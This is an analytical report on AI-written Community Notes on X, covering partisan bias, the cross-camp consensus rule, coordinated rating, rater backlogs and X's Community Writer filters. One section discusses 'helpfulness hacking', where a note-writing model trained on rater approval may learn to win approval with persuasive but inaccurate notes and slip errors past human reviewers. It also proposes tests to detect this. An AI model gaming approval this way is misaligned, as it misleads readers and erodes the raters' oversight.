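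Other explanations may account for part of the gap. The random sample counted posts regardless of how many people saw them, whereas volunteers tend to write notes on prominent posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that just 1,000 accounts attracted 36% of all proposed notes. They also found that, among American posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users got a Helpful note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. But they could study only posts that still existed. If left-leaning users more often delete a post after a note appears on it, the true gap is smaller.

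Whether a note is rated helpful also depends on how readily raters on the poster's own side approve it. If Republican raters approve notes on fellow Republicans more readily than Democratic raters approve notes on fellow Democrats, more notes on Republicans' posts will pass even when both parties' posts deserve them equally. Neither study had fact-checkers judge the posts, which could have tested this. A real difference in what people post probably explains much of the gap, but the ratio of 2.3 doesn't measure how much more often Republicans mislead.

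### Which posts the AI note writers examine

AI note writers choose from posts that users have questioned, so any partisan pattern in users' requests carries over into the drafts. Several fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed thought people flag posts more out of political allegiance than concern for accuracy.

X's own AI writer then ranks the candidates with a model that predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note. According to Miller and colleagues, the model uses the post's text, its engagement, the author's following, and how notes on the author's earlier posts fared. The ranking saves raters' time, but posts on subjects where raters usually deadlock will tend to rank lower. It may also perpetuate past differences, because an author whose posts have often received Helpful notes will probably get more scrutiny than one with no such history, even when their latest posts are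 equally misleading. This is defensible, since an author's record is relevant evidence, but it doesn't give each post equal scrutiny.

### How raters on each side judge AI notes

Li and Bakker used X's viewpoint numbers to sort raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups. Their statistical model estimates how much higher each group rated the AI notes than the human ones, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 100 and "somewhat helpful" as 50.

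| Raters | AI notes' advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 9.5 |
| Neutral | 9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 1.2 |

The advantage among right-leaning raters is small enough that it could be due to chance. In a second version of the model, raters' viewpoints lie on a continuous scale from left to right. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, but faster on the right. Based on the model's coefficients, it reaches zero at about 0.55 on the right and about 1.0 on the left. Li and Bakker chose the general shape of the curve in advance, so its ends are less certain than its middle.

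The program's advantage came almost entirely from raters who were not right-leaning. Right-leaning raters as a group did not prefer human notes, so these results don't show that they reject AI-written corrections. The program's sources may partly explain the difference. It was instructed to use sources from across the political spectrum, but it cited the BBC in 4.2% of its notes, the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% and CNN in 2.4%. Volunteers cited each of these in about 1% of their notes or fewer.

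The political views of the people who write human notes may also matter. Andreou and Sirivianos found that volunteers tend to write notes that match their own political position (a correlation of 0.54). Committed raters on either side can therefore find human notes that suit them, while a program that aims for the centre writes less that suits them. That could explain why the advantage shrinks at both extremes, but not why it shrinks faster on the right.

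### Political lean in models and their sources

A draft can lean politically because of the model or the pages the model reads. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were less politically biased overall than the articles themselves. But when a summary of a neutral article leaned, it usually leaned the same way as the outlet. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% got a left-leaning one. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none got a right-leaning one. This pattern may partly reflect differences between the outlets' articles that the researchers' measure of neutrality missed.

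The results also varied by subject. On gender and diversity, 14% of neutral articles got a left-leaning summary and 3% got a right-leaning one. On abortion, the figures were 10% and 4%. A model that looks balanced on average can therefore still favor one side on the subjects where people are most likely to look for bias.

Models can exaggerate political differences without favouring one side. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI and published by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia's articles placed liberal politicians further to the left and conservatives further to the right than Wikipedia's did, possibly because the model writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. The study found no sign that Grokipedia favoured politicians whom Musk had supported. Its measure can't always distinguish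 taking a politician's side from describing their positions. Nobody has shown that Grok does the same when it writes notes, but if it does, their wording could reflect whichever side writes most about a subject.

Human writers also choose sources that suit their politics. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the lean of the news outlets that contributors cited correlated strongly (0.74) with the contributors' viewpoint numbers. Raters seem to penalise this. Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier research in which notes that linked to highly biased sources on either side got lower ratings. Official records may be easier for both sides to accept, but DiResta's bot often can't retrieve them and has to cite journalists and fact-checkers instead, whom part of the audience already distrusts.

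### What the consensus rule costs

X's algorithm requires agreement across political camps, so well-supported corrections on partisan subjects may never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
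| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes on leading political figures of either side rarely become Helpful. Renault and colleagues found that 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts did. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, about 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes got a Helpful one. By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became Helpful. These rates don't show how many good notes the rule blocked, because people may write worse notes about politicians and elections than about scams.

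The rumour that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes in the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary was unusually easy to check. According to PolitiFact, the screenshots behind it showed updated totals for his rivals Karen Bass (130,429) and Nithya Raman (71,470), but Pratt's old total of 86,323 instead of his updated 108,193.

DiResta downloaded X's public data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, many citing the county's official results, and eight defended it. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status. A university dashboard that tracks notes classified nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than short of ratings.

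People on both sides of American politics had rejected the claim. The Democratic governor's press office called it a lie, and Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and called it false. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a 'red mirage'?* (2026) argued that claims of a rigged vote overlooked the state's slow count and late-arriving postal ballots. One note, which cited the prosecutor, CNN and the Los Angeles Times, eventually became Helpful. But it was on a sarcastic post, and the posts quoted in that post still had no notes.

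DiResta concludes that a faction committed to a false claim can in effect veto its correction. The ratings show that people disagreed but not why, and some raters may have had honest objections to particular notes. But such objections are unlikely to explain why 51 notes by different writers using different sources failed. AI programs had written 13 of these notes, which fared no better than the rest. Faster drafting helps when nobody has written a good note, but here volunteers had written dozens.

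The rule also holds back notes that divide people along lines other than party. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters between left and right. X published 71.5% of these notes when raters also agreed along a second line, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions, but only 11.7% when raters were furthest apart on that line. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a check that compares only Republicans with Democrats would miss this divide.

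### Is a rejected correction worth publishing?

Defenders of the consensus rule argue that a correction rejected by one side will persuade few of the people who most need it. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared community notes with simple expert flags on misleading posts. When shown a note instead of a flag, Trump supporters rated misleading posts that suited their politics 4.5 percentage points more misleading, and Biden supporters 2.4 points more. Notes can therefore persuade people whom a bare warning doesn't. However, the notes, unlike the flags, explained what was wrong, and that explanation may have persuaded people more than the crowd's approval did.

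The rule may also make raters less partisan. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compared contributors' ratings before and after the bridging algorithm replaced majority voting in 2022. A measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and the split also weakened among people who were active in both periods. Negative ratings became more common but followed the division between camps less closely. The program was growing and changing in other ways at the time, so the new rule may not have caused all of this. One drawback was that a smaller share of notes received a verdict under the new algorithm.

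The main reply to the persuasion argument is that committed partisans aren't the only readers. Millions of people saw the Los Angeles posts, and many presumably had no firm opinion about the count. The absence of a note can also mislead readers, because those used to seeing notes on false posts may assume that a post without one is accurate. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which Andreou and Sirivianos describe, attaching warnings to some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. A strict consensus rule also rewards a side for refusing to concede anything, because its own false claims then stay free of notes.

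ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed more than a year of notes in *The trust-consensus paradox*. It found that the features that make Community Notes credible also limit what it can do about polarising content. Requiring agreement across political camps makes sense for notes published in the community's name, but readers should not need that agreement to see an official vote count. A platform could keep the rule for community notes and also show corrections from named fact-checkers, so readers would know whom to hold responsible.

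### Organised rating

A note is published only if accounts that the algorithm places in different camps support it. This makes it easier for a group to suppress a true note than to publish a false one, because suppressing a note only requires preventing agreement.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They regularly posted notes, sometimes identically worded, arguing that posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts needed no correction. They also voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. They targeted notes on 84 posts, and an unusually large share of those notes lost their Helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and acknowledges that their objections were sometimes right and that they failed to remove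 some of the notes. Other raters may also have turned against the notes during a heated campaign, so the five accounts may not have caused every loss.

Simulations suggest that small groups can have this effect. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) modelled the system with synthetic data and concluded that 5% to 20% of raters acting in bad faith can suppress the helpful notes they target. Five percent of raters would be tens of thousands of people across X, but only one person on a note with 20 ratings.

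The conservative outlet The Federalist has also alleged organised rating. In October 2024, it reported that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign had used a chat server to direct volunteers to vote down notes, according to The Express Tribune's *Kamala Harris campaign accused of social media manipulation to sway public opinion* (2024). The allegation comes from a political opponent and lacks the kind of rating data that Indicator analysed.

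X can look for groups that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way within a short time. But people who sincerely share a political opinion also rate notes alike. If X penalised similarity alone, it would penalise these people too, and it might miss groups that coordinate on some notes but vary their ratings on other subjects.

### Outside English and the United States

Most notes concern the United States, followed by Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and France. Since X built the algorithm around American politics, it might have measured disagreements elsewhere poorly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in 13 countries and found the algorithm's viewpoint numbers followed each country's main political divide reasonably well. In Japan and Brazil, that divide also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

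The greater problem is a shortage of raters. X publishes 10.85% of notes worldwide but only 7.76% of those in Greek. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, and of the languages they compared, only Hindi remained below the global rate. The algorithm seems fair to most small languages once people rate the notes, but too few people do. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, examined 671,358 notes written since September 2024 and also found very uneven participation across languages. One of Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees, a fact-checker in Southeast Asia, rarely saw notes on X.

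AI can draft notes in these languages, but it can't supply the raters. The drafts may also be spread unevenly across languages, because a few operators decide which ones their programs cover. Indicator found in May 2026 that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes, and that the languages and topics of those notes reflected how operators had set up the accounts. X's collaborative notes also began with a check that rejects drafts in any language but English. Fact-checkers say that models built in one part of the world can misinterpret claims from another. A local reviewer might notice such a mistake at once, but a small language community has few reviewers.

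### Tests that a deployer can run

An organisation that runs a drafting program can test the program itself for political bias by changing the party in a claim while keeping the facts the same. This is difficult with real politicians, because a claim that is true of one may be false of the other, so the tester invents a candidate. The tester writes a claim about the candidate's voting record, supplies a page of evidence, and makes two copies that differ only in the candidate's party. The program should reach the same verdict on both, in equally firm language.

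Suppose the tester runs 200 such pairs and the program treats the two copies differently in 30 of them. If the inconsistency were random, about 15 of those would go against each party. If 22 of the 30 go against the same party, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. Human reviewers can take the same test if each reviewer sees only one copy from each pair.

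To detect bias in how a program searches the web, the tester needs pairs of real subjects of similar difficulty, because invented candidates can't reveal it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses such pairs, giving a model the same kind of request about one topic associated with the left and one with the right. An evaluating model then compares the answers, scores the difference from 0 to 2 and records which side the difference favours. The evaluating model may itself be politically biased, so people from both sides should check a sample of its scores.

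Auditing real errors by the speaker's side requires more work. Checking only published corrections would be misleading. In the example at the start of this section, 36% of the corrections of group B were wrong, compared with 20% for group A, although the checker was equally accurate about both. The auditors also need posts that the program examined but didn't correct. They can then calculate the share of each side's misleading posts that the program missed and the share of each side's accurate posts that it wrongly corrected. They would need about 430 accurate posts from each side to detect a difference if the program wrongly corrected 5% of one side's accurate posts and 10% of the other's. They should save every post when the program first examines it, so that later deletions don't distort the comparison.

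The auditors and reviewers should differ in party and in how much they trust institutions. Their affiliations should probably stay private, because in Juncosa and colleagues' experiment, pairs who knew each other's party improved their notes much less than pairs who didn't. Each reviewer should record a judgment before hearing the others. If they then disagree about tone, the editor can change the wording. If they disagree about a fact, the editor should check the source again. Unlike X's algorithm, the editor can publish a well-supported correction over one reviewer's objection, as long as the reasons are recorded.

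## What happens when drafts outnumber reviewers?

Raters never reach a verdict on most Community Notes, and this was already true before AI programs began writing them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that 9.4% of the notes written between January 2024 and June 2026 became Helpful and 87.1% had no verdict. DiResta put the undecided share at 88% in October 2026 and found that it had been fairly stable for three years. AI writers add to this backlog much faster than people can.

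### Too few ratings or too little agreement

Ratings are plentiful overall but unevenly spread, because contributors choose which notes to rate. R Street's data contain about 33.6 million ratings on 424,000 notes, an average of 79 per note, while a note generally needs only ten to become Helpful. Yet more than half of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026.

Raters also seem to avoid hard work. A 2026 study by Wack, Warren and Alam, cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, found that claims are less likely to be rated if they take more effort to research, define and refute. An AI program may research such a claim in minutes, but its note can still wait indefinitely, because anyone who rates it conscientiously has to repeat some of the research.

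Many other notes have enough ratings but still get no verdict. Of roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes in R Street's data, only 7,040 had too few ratings. X's filter for politically divided ratings held back the rest. R Street estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 would become Helpful if enough people rated them, which would more than double the number of AI notes shown.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. It assumes that these notes would be rated Helpful as often as notes that reached a verdict, about 88% of the time. But most AI notes with enough ratings never reach a verdict because raters disagree. Counting those notes too, only about 26% of AI notes with enough ratings became Helpful. At that rate, the 7,040 notes would yield about 1,800 more Helpful ones. More raters would help, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

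R Street also proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. This would probably get more notes published for the same effort, but new writers would wait longer for the ratings they need to build a record. It would also favour X itself, which now writes the most successful notes.

### What a successful note costs in ratings

R Street divided all the ratings on each kind of note by the number of notes that became Helpful, and got 304 ratings per Helpful AI note and 908 per Helpful human note. At R Street's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, volunteers spend nearly eight hours for every AI note that reaches the public and nearly 23 hours for every human one.

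These figures count all ratings, including those on notes that failed and those added after a note was already on display, so they don't measure how many ratings a note needs. Human notes also received more ratings, averaging 81 each compared with 55 for AI notes. If AI notes had averaged 81 and still succeeded at the same rate, their figure would have been about 450.

The two groups of notes also had different purposes. More than a sixth of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading. X does not display such notes under posts, but people still spend time rating them. R Street counts those ratings against human writers.

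Li and Bakker's field test allows a closer comparison, because its human notes were on posts that their AI program had also written about. Their averages work out at about 455 ratings per successful AI note and 610 per successful human note. AI notes still took fewer ratings per success, but by a quarter instead of two-thirds. This comparison is also imperfect, because about half the posts with an AI note had no human note, and those posts may have attracted fewer raters.

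AI notes also waste raters' time when no note is needed. In R Street's data, about one in six ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the note was not needed. Volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on those ratings over seven months, again assuming 1.5 minutes per rating.

### How X's own writer saves ratings

X's Community Writer can draft far more notes than people could rate, so its engineers built it to predict how raters would judge its drafts and discard most of them. Miller and colleagues describe each step.

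A model first estimates which posts are likely to get a Helpful note from any writer. It drops posts that few people have seen, since a note there would be unlikely to collect ten ratings. X switches this model off for the Small feed, where several users have asked for a note on each post. In the XXL feed, where a single weak signal is enough to include a post, the model lets through only 17% of posts.

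Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and write drafts, and ClaimOpinion, the small model that predicts raters' reactions, picks the best draft from each. Further models decide whether to submit it:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is a version of Grok that X trained to predict whether raters will approve a given note on a given post. It judges each draft five times and is stricter when fewer users have asked for a note.
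- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures. It rejects drafts that repeat a specific, recognisable mistake.
- The Screenshot Rejector compares posts that have pictures or video with the cited pages, taking several frames from a video. If a draft fails, the model checks it three more times, and the draft must pass all three.

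After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute. The model's input is the number of raters from each side of the viewpoint scale who chose each rating and tag. When a note has three or four ratings, the model withdraws it only if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. From five ratings on, the required confidence is lower.

The table shows how many posts got through each stage in the smallest and largest feeds over four weeks of June 2026.

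| Stage | Small feed | XXL feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 11,995 | 682,889 |
| Posts the first model let through | 11,995 | 116,649 |
| Posts with a draft | 6,938 | 76,787 |
| Posts with a submitted note | 1,969 | 8,981 |
| Posts with a Helpful note | 206 | 946 |

In both feeds, about one in ten posts with a submitted note got a Helpful note. The XXL feed contains a much smaller share of posts that deserve a note, so the filters had to remove far more to reach the same rate.

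Across all feeds in June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. That is about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as everyone else's notes received. Miller and colleagues also calculated that 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

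The savings come with losses, because the first model discards about a quarter of the posts in the XXL feed that people successfully corrected. This cuts the feed's coverage of such posts from 73% to 56%. The Deletion Model can also lose a sound note if its first few raters happen to dislike it, because nobody can rate a note after the program withdraws it.

### Judging drafts selected to please

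All these filters except the Screenshot Rejector are designed to predict or follow raters' opinions. So is the main writing model, which X calls CN Grok and trained partly on what people had found helpful in the past. Volunteer raters still make the final decision on every note, but they choose among drafts that software has selected as ones raters will probably like.

This changes the raters' job. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drafts are wrong. Sixty contain mistakes that raters catch 80% of the time, such as an obviously wrong date, and 40 contain mistakes that they catch 30% of the time, such as a misread law. Without a filter, raters stop 60 of the 100 and let 40 through. Now suppose a filter that predicts their verdicts removes 50 of the easy mistakes and ten of the hard ones. Raters then stop 17 of the remaining 40 and let 23 through.

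The filter has reduced the number of wrong notes that readers see. But the raters' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 43%, because the filter has already removed most of the mistakes they could have caught. If the operator then uses the time saved to submit twice as many drafts, 46 wrong notes get through, more than without the filter.

Training could have a larger effect than filtering, because it changes what the model writes. Li and colleagues call the danger of training on helpfulness scores "helpfulness hacking". They point out that a helpfulness score measures approval, which doesn't perfectly match accuracy. A model trained to raise the score will learn whatever raises it. Better evidence can raise it, but so may a neutral tone and an impressive list of sources, even when the note is wrong. The danger could grow as models improve, since a more capable model can make a convincing case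 for almost any claim.

That paper's three authors from X recognised the risk before X built the kind of writer it applies to. They later helped write the paper that describes CN Grok.

The problem may be limited for two reasons. Raters penalize mistakes they notice, so a model that learns from their ratings should learn to avoid at least those. Writing accurately may also be the easiest way to please people who disagree about politics, since at least one side will have a motive to look for errors. But neither argument applies to mistakes that both sides miss, and learning from approval doesn't teach the model to avoid those.

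Li and colleagues suggest several safeguards besides having models debate each note. Models that write notes could use tools that verify sources automatically, both during training and when writing. X could also adjust its scoring algorithm so that polished AI prose doesn't outweigh a rougher human note with more substance. To reduce the number of ratings needed, software could show raters a few clearly different notes on a post instead of five near-copies. It could also attach a note that people have already approved to new posts making the same claim, but this would fail if the new post differed in some detail or if people thought it didn't need a note.

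The proposal to verify sources addresses accuracy most directly, because its result doesn't depend on what raters like. The Screenshot Rejector is a partial version that covers only posts with pictures or video.

R Street suggests that AI could also rate notes, using several models trained on the ratings of people with different politics and giving their ratings less weight than people's. This would clear much of the backlog. But these models would predict human approval, as the filters already do, so they would probably miss the same mistakes. Using them would also end the rule that only people decide, which Li and colleagues treat as the basis of the system's legitimacy.

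### What would show that it is happening

Nobody has shown that AI writers on X have learned to win approval with inaccurate notes. Li and colleagues argue that this could happen but present no data. The success rates can't show whether it is happening, because they would rise if the notes became either more accurate or only more persuasive.

X already has the notes needed for a good test of helpfulness hacking. On a random 10% of posts, it let the Community Writer submit a note by Grok 4.20, a general model, as well as one by CN Grok. Fact-checkers could compare the two notes on each post without knowing which model wrote each. If CN Grok's notes won more approval but contained more errors, or cited sources that supported them less well, that would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. If CN Grok's notes were more accurate as well as more popular, the training would have worked as X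 intended. The fact-checkers would need to examine about 750 notes by each model to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 3% and 6%.

The test would be even better if it included drafts that the rejectors had discarded, since raters see only notes that have already been predicted several times to win approval. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the gap between approval and accuracy was growing. It would be a warning sign if a smaller share of raters tagged notes as incorrect while fact-checkers kept finding errors at the same rate.

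The model that selects posts could cause a slower problem. It learns from which posts received a Helpful note, regardless of who wrote the note. If the Community Writer avoids a subject and the number of human writers falls, posts on that subject will receive fewer Helpful notes, and the model may learn to skip them. An auditor could check for this by asking people to write notes on a random sample of skipped posts and counting how many of those notes become Helpful.

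### Half the notes from one operator

AI accounts wrote a small share of the notes shown to the public when CJR counted them in autumn 2025, and most of them when Indicator did so in May 2026.

| Period | Accounts counted | Share of all visible notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | Eight AI accounts | 5% to 10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street) | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
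| June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 (DiResta) | Six accounts running X's Community Writer | 55% |

The methods differ somewhat between rows, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it. The AI-written share, including collaborative notes, peaked at 58.8% on 5 May 2026, according to the online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

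By October, X clearly held most of this power, though in May Indicator had thought it was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. X had created Community Notes partly so that users, rather than the platform, would decide what counted as misleading.

X's engineers point out that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers, runs separately from the company's internal systems, and must meet the same entry requirements and quotas. But X still has advantages over those developers. DiResta notes that it can run its own models and search its own posts without paying for access, and can afford to draft hundreds of thousands of notes. When the Community Writer and another AI writer both propose notes on a post, the Community Writer's arrives first 90% of the time.

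X has another advantage because its terms prohibit developers from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model, as Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote. An outsider therefore probably couldn't build an equivalent of CN Grok. The Community Writer's lead isn't good evidence that it writes better notes. About 9% of its notes, including those it withdraws, become Helpful, a rate DiResta found to be similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific humans.

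Human raters limit what X can do with this position, because X can't publish a note without their approval. But raters can only judge notes that have been proposed, so X could make its AI writer neglect a subject, including criticism of the company or its owner, by changing a prompt or a threshold. There is no evidence that it has done so. X has published the program's code and prompts, which makes some kinds of bias easier to find. But most of CN Grok's behaviour comes from training, so its prompt is short and reveals little about how it treats different subjects.

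Relying on one operator also makes the system fragile. If X withdrew the Community Writer or a faulty update spoiled its drafts, readers could lose half of their notes at once. Volunteer output was also concentrated, and according to Indicator, the most productive 1% of writers produced almost a third of Helpful notes in 2024. But those writers were separate people with different interests and sources, so they were unlikely to all stop or make the same mistake on the same day.

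### Sameness of style

Li and colleagues worry that AI notes will converge on a bland, inoffensive style and crowd out livelier human writing. AI notes already differ from human ones on average. In R Street's data, the median AI note had 363 characters, including links, compared with 245 for human notes. Every AI note had a link, with an average of 2.2, compared with 1.4 for human notes. In the field test, Li and Bakker's program wrote more negatively than the volunteers but used less abusive language.

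These differences don't show that AI notes are becoming more alike. That would require measuring the similarity between notes by different writers over time. Some uniformity in style is harmless, and readers may prefer it. Uniformity in research is more worrying because AI writers rely heavily on the same few news and fact-checking sites, so if one of those makes a mistake, many notes could repeat it. Volunteers' links to other posts on X give the program a different kind of evidence.

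### Are human writers leaving?

The number of people writing at least one note a month rose above 20,000 by the end of 2023 and settled around 40,000 in the second half of 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number had mostly declined that year. Many more people rate notes, and about 605,000 people now write or rate at least one a month.

Writers began to leave sooner well before AI could have driven them away. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Most of that decline came before September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writer.

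AI writers could still speed up the decline by making human notes less likely to appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether publication keeps people writing by comparing newcomers whose first notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes scored just below it. Which side such notes fall on is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. But the uncertainty range runs from a 3-point decrease to a 24-point increase, so publication may have made no difference.

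For a short time in May 2025, X accidentally displayed no notes, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Many people kept contributing, either because they didn't notice or because they had other reasons to take part. It is unclear how long they would have continued.

R Street found that people wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, with no sign that AI was displacing them. However, AI accounts wrote only 12.7% of notes that March, and by June X's AI writer alone wrote 41%. R Street's data therefore end before most of the increase in AI-written notes that might have discouraged people from writing.

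More recent figures suggest that fewer human-written notes now reach the public. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes becoming Helpful each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of these notes, as DiResta found for September, then for every 100 notes that became Helpful a year earlier, everyone else now wrote about 84. Those 84 include notes by other AI writers, so the number by humans had fallen by at least a sixth. This is only a rough estimate because the two sources cover slightly different dates, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also found that the number of published notes written by humans was far below its peak.

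This doesn't necessarily mean people have lost interest. Some may see a good AI note already there and move on, which saves effort and leaves readers no worse off. Miller and colleagues suggest this explains why no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a Helpful note. Others may still write notes but lose raters to an AI note that arrived earlier. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that the program's most active users appreciate AI writers and have requested features for them, though he has an obvious interest in that view.

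The chatbot version of Grok may also draw people away from Community Notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite Zhou and Hou's finding that engagement with the notes fell when X introduced Grok. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a post is true gets an answer in seconds, while a volunteer's note will probably never appear.

A loss of human writers would affect some subjects more than others. In June, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues found that human notes often did well on subjects that were changing quickly or required close knowledge. A loss of writers could also reduce the number of raters, because the right to write notes is X's main reward for rating them.

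## Is human review worth the delay it adds?

A correction that waits for approval misses everyone who reads the post in the meantime. If the correction is right, those readers are worse off without it, so review is worthwhile only if the mistakes it stops would have done more damage than the delay does. As models have become better at research, the case for skipping review has grown stronger.

### What a late correction loses

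Two large studies measured how notes affect a post's spread on X, using notes from before AI writers joined. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with an average of posts that had spread in much the same way but never got a visible note. Once a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than its comparison. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the spread came before the note.

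| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts in the slowest group gained more views after their notes appeared than their comparison posts did, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method and 20 months of data. They estimated that notes cut reposts by 61.2% after they appeared, but cut total reposts by only 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while half of the reposts a post received in its first 36 hours typically came within 6.25 hours. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, the total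 reduction would have been 52.3%. Notes that appeared after 24 hours made no clear difference to the total.

Notes don't seem to have a lasting effect on the people they correct, so a late note probably can't make up for its delay by improving their later posts. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. On average, corrected users posted about as much as before, and about the same share of their posts was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts posted 10.2% more. A note's benefit therefore depends mostly on reaching the readers of that one post in time.

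Review causes only part of the delay. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined posts from spring 2025 that users had asked Grok about. The median first request for a note came 7.5 hours after the post, the first written note after 10 hours and the first Helpful note after 21. These medians cover different sets of posts, so the gaps between them are only approximate, but it seems to have taken about as long for somebody to notice a post and write a note as for the note to be approved. Without review, AI-written notes would still not be immediate, because half the posts in even X's largest feed are more than three hours old. Professional fact-checkers are slower. Wack, Duskin and Hodel, cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), found that political fact-checks around midterm elections came out a median of four days after a story first appeared.

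### When the model is better than its reviewer

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, gave his latest AI agent 82 photographs from X and ran it overnight. One photograph supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, which did not go on sale until June 2005. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) calls the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do.

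Few human reviewers would have known the Xbox release date, and a reviewer who repeated the research could spend hours on a single picture. But Caulfield was judging his own program, and he published only a few of the 82 checks and no count of mistakes. Even he writes that the output "requires human validation". He expects fact-checkers to remain, and to be supervising large batches of AI work by the middle of 2027.

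A reviewer who knows less than the model may also make its work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

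| Results included | Combination compared with the better of human or AI (g) |
|---|---|
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| AI better than humans alone | −0.54 |
| Humans better than AI alone | +0.46 |

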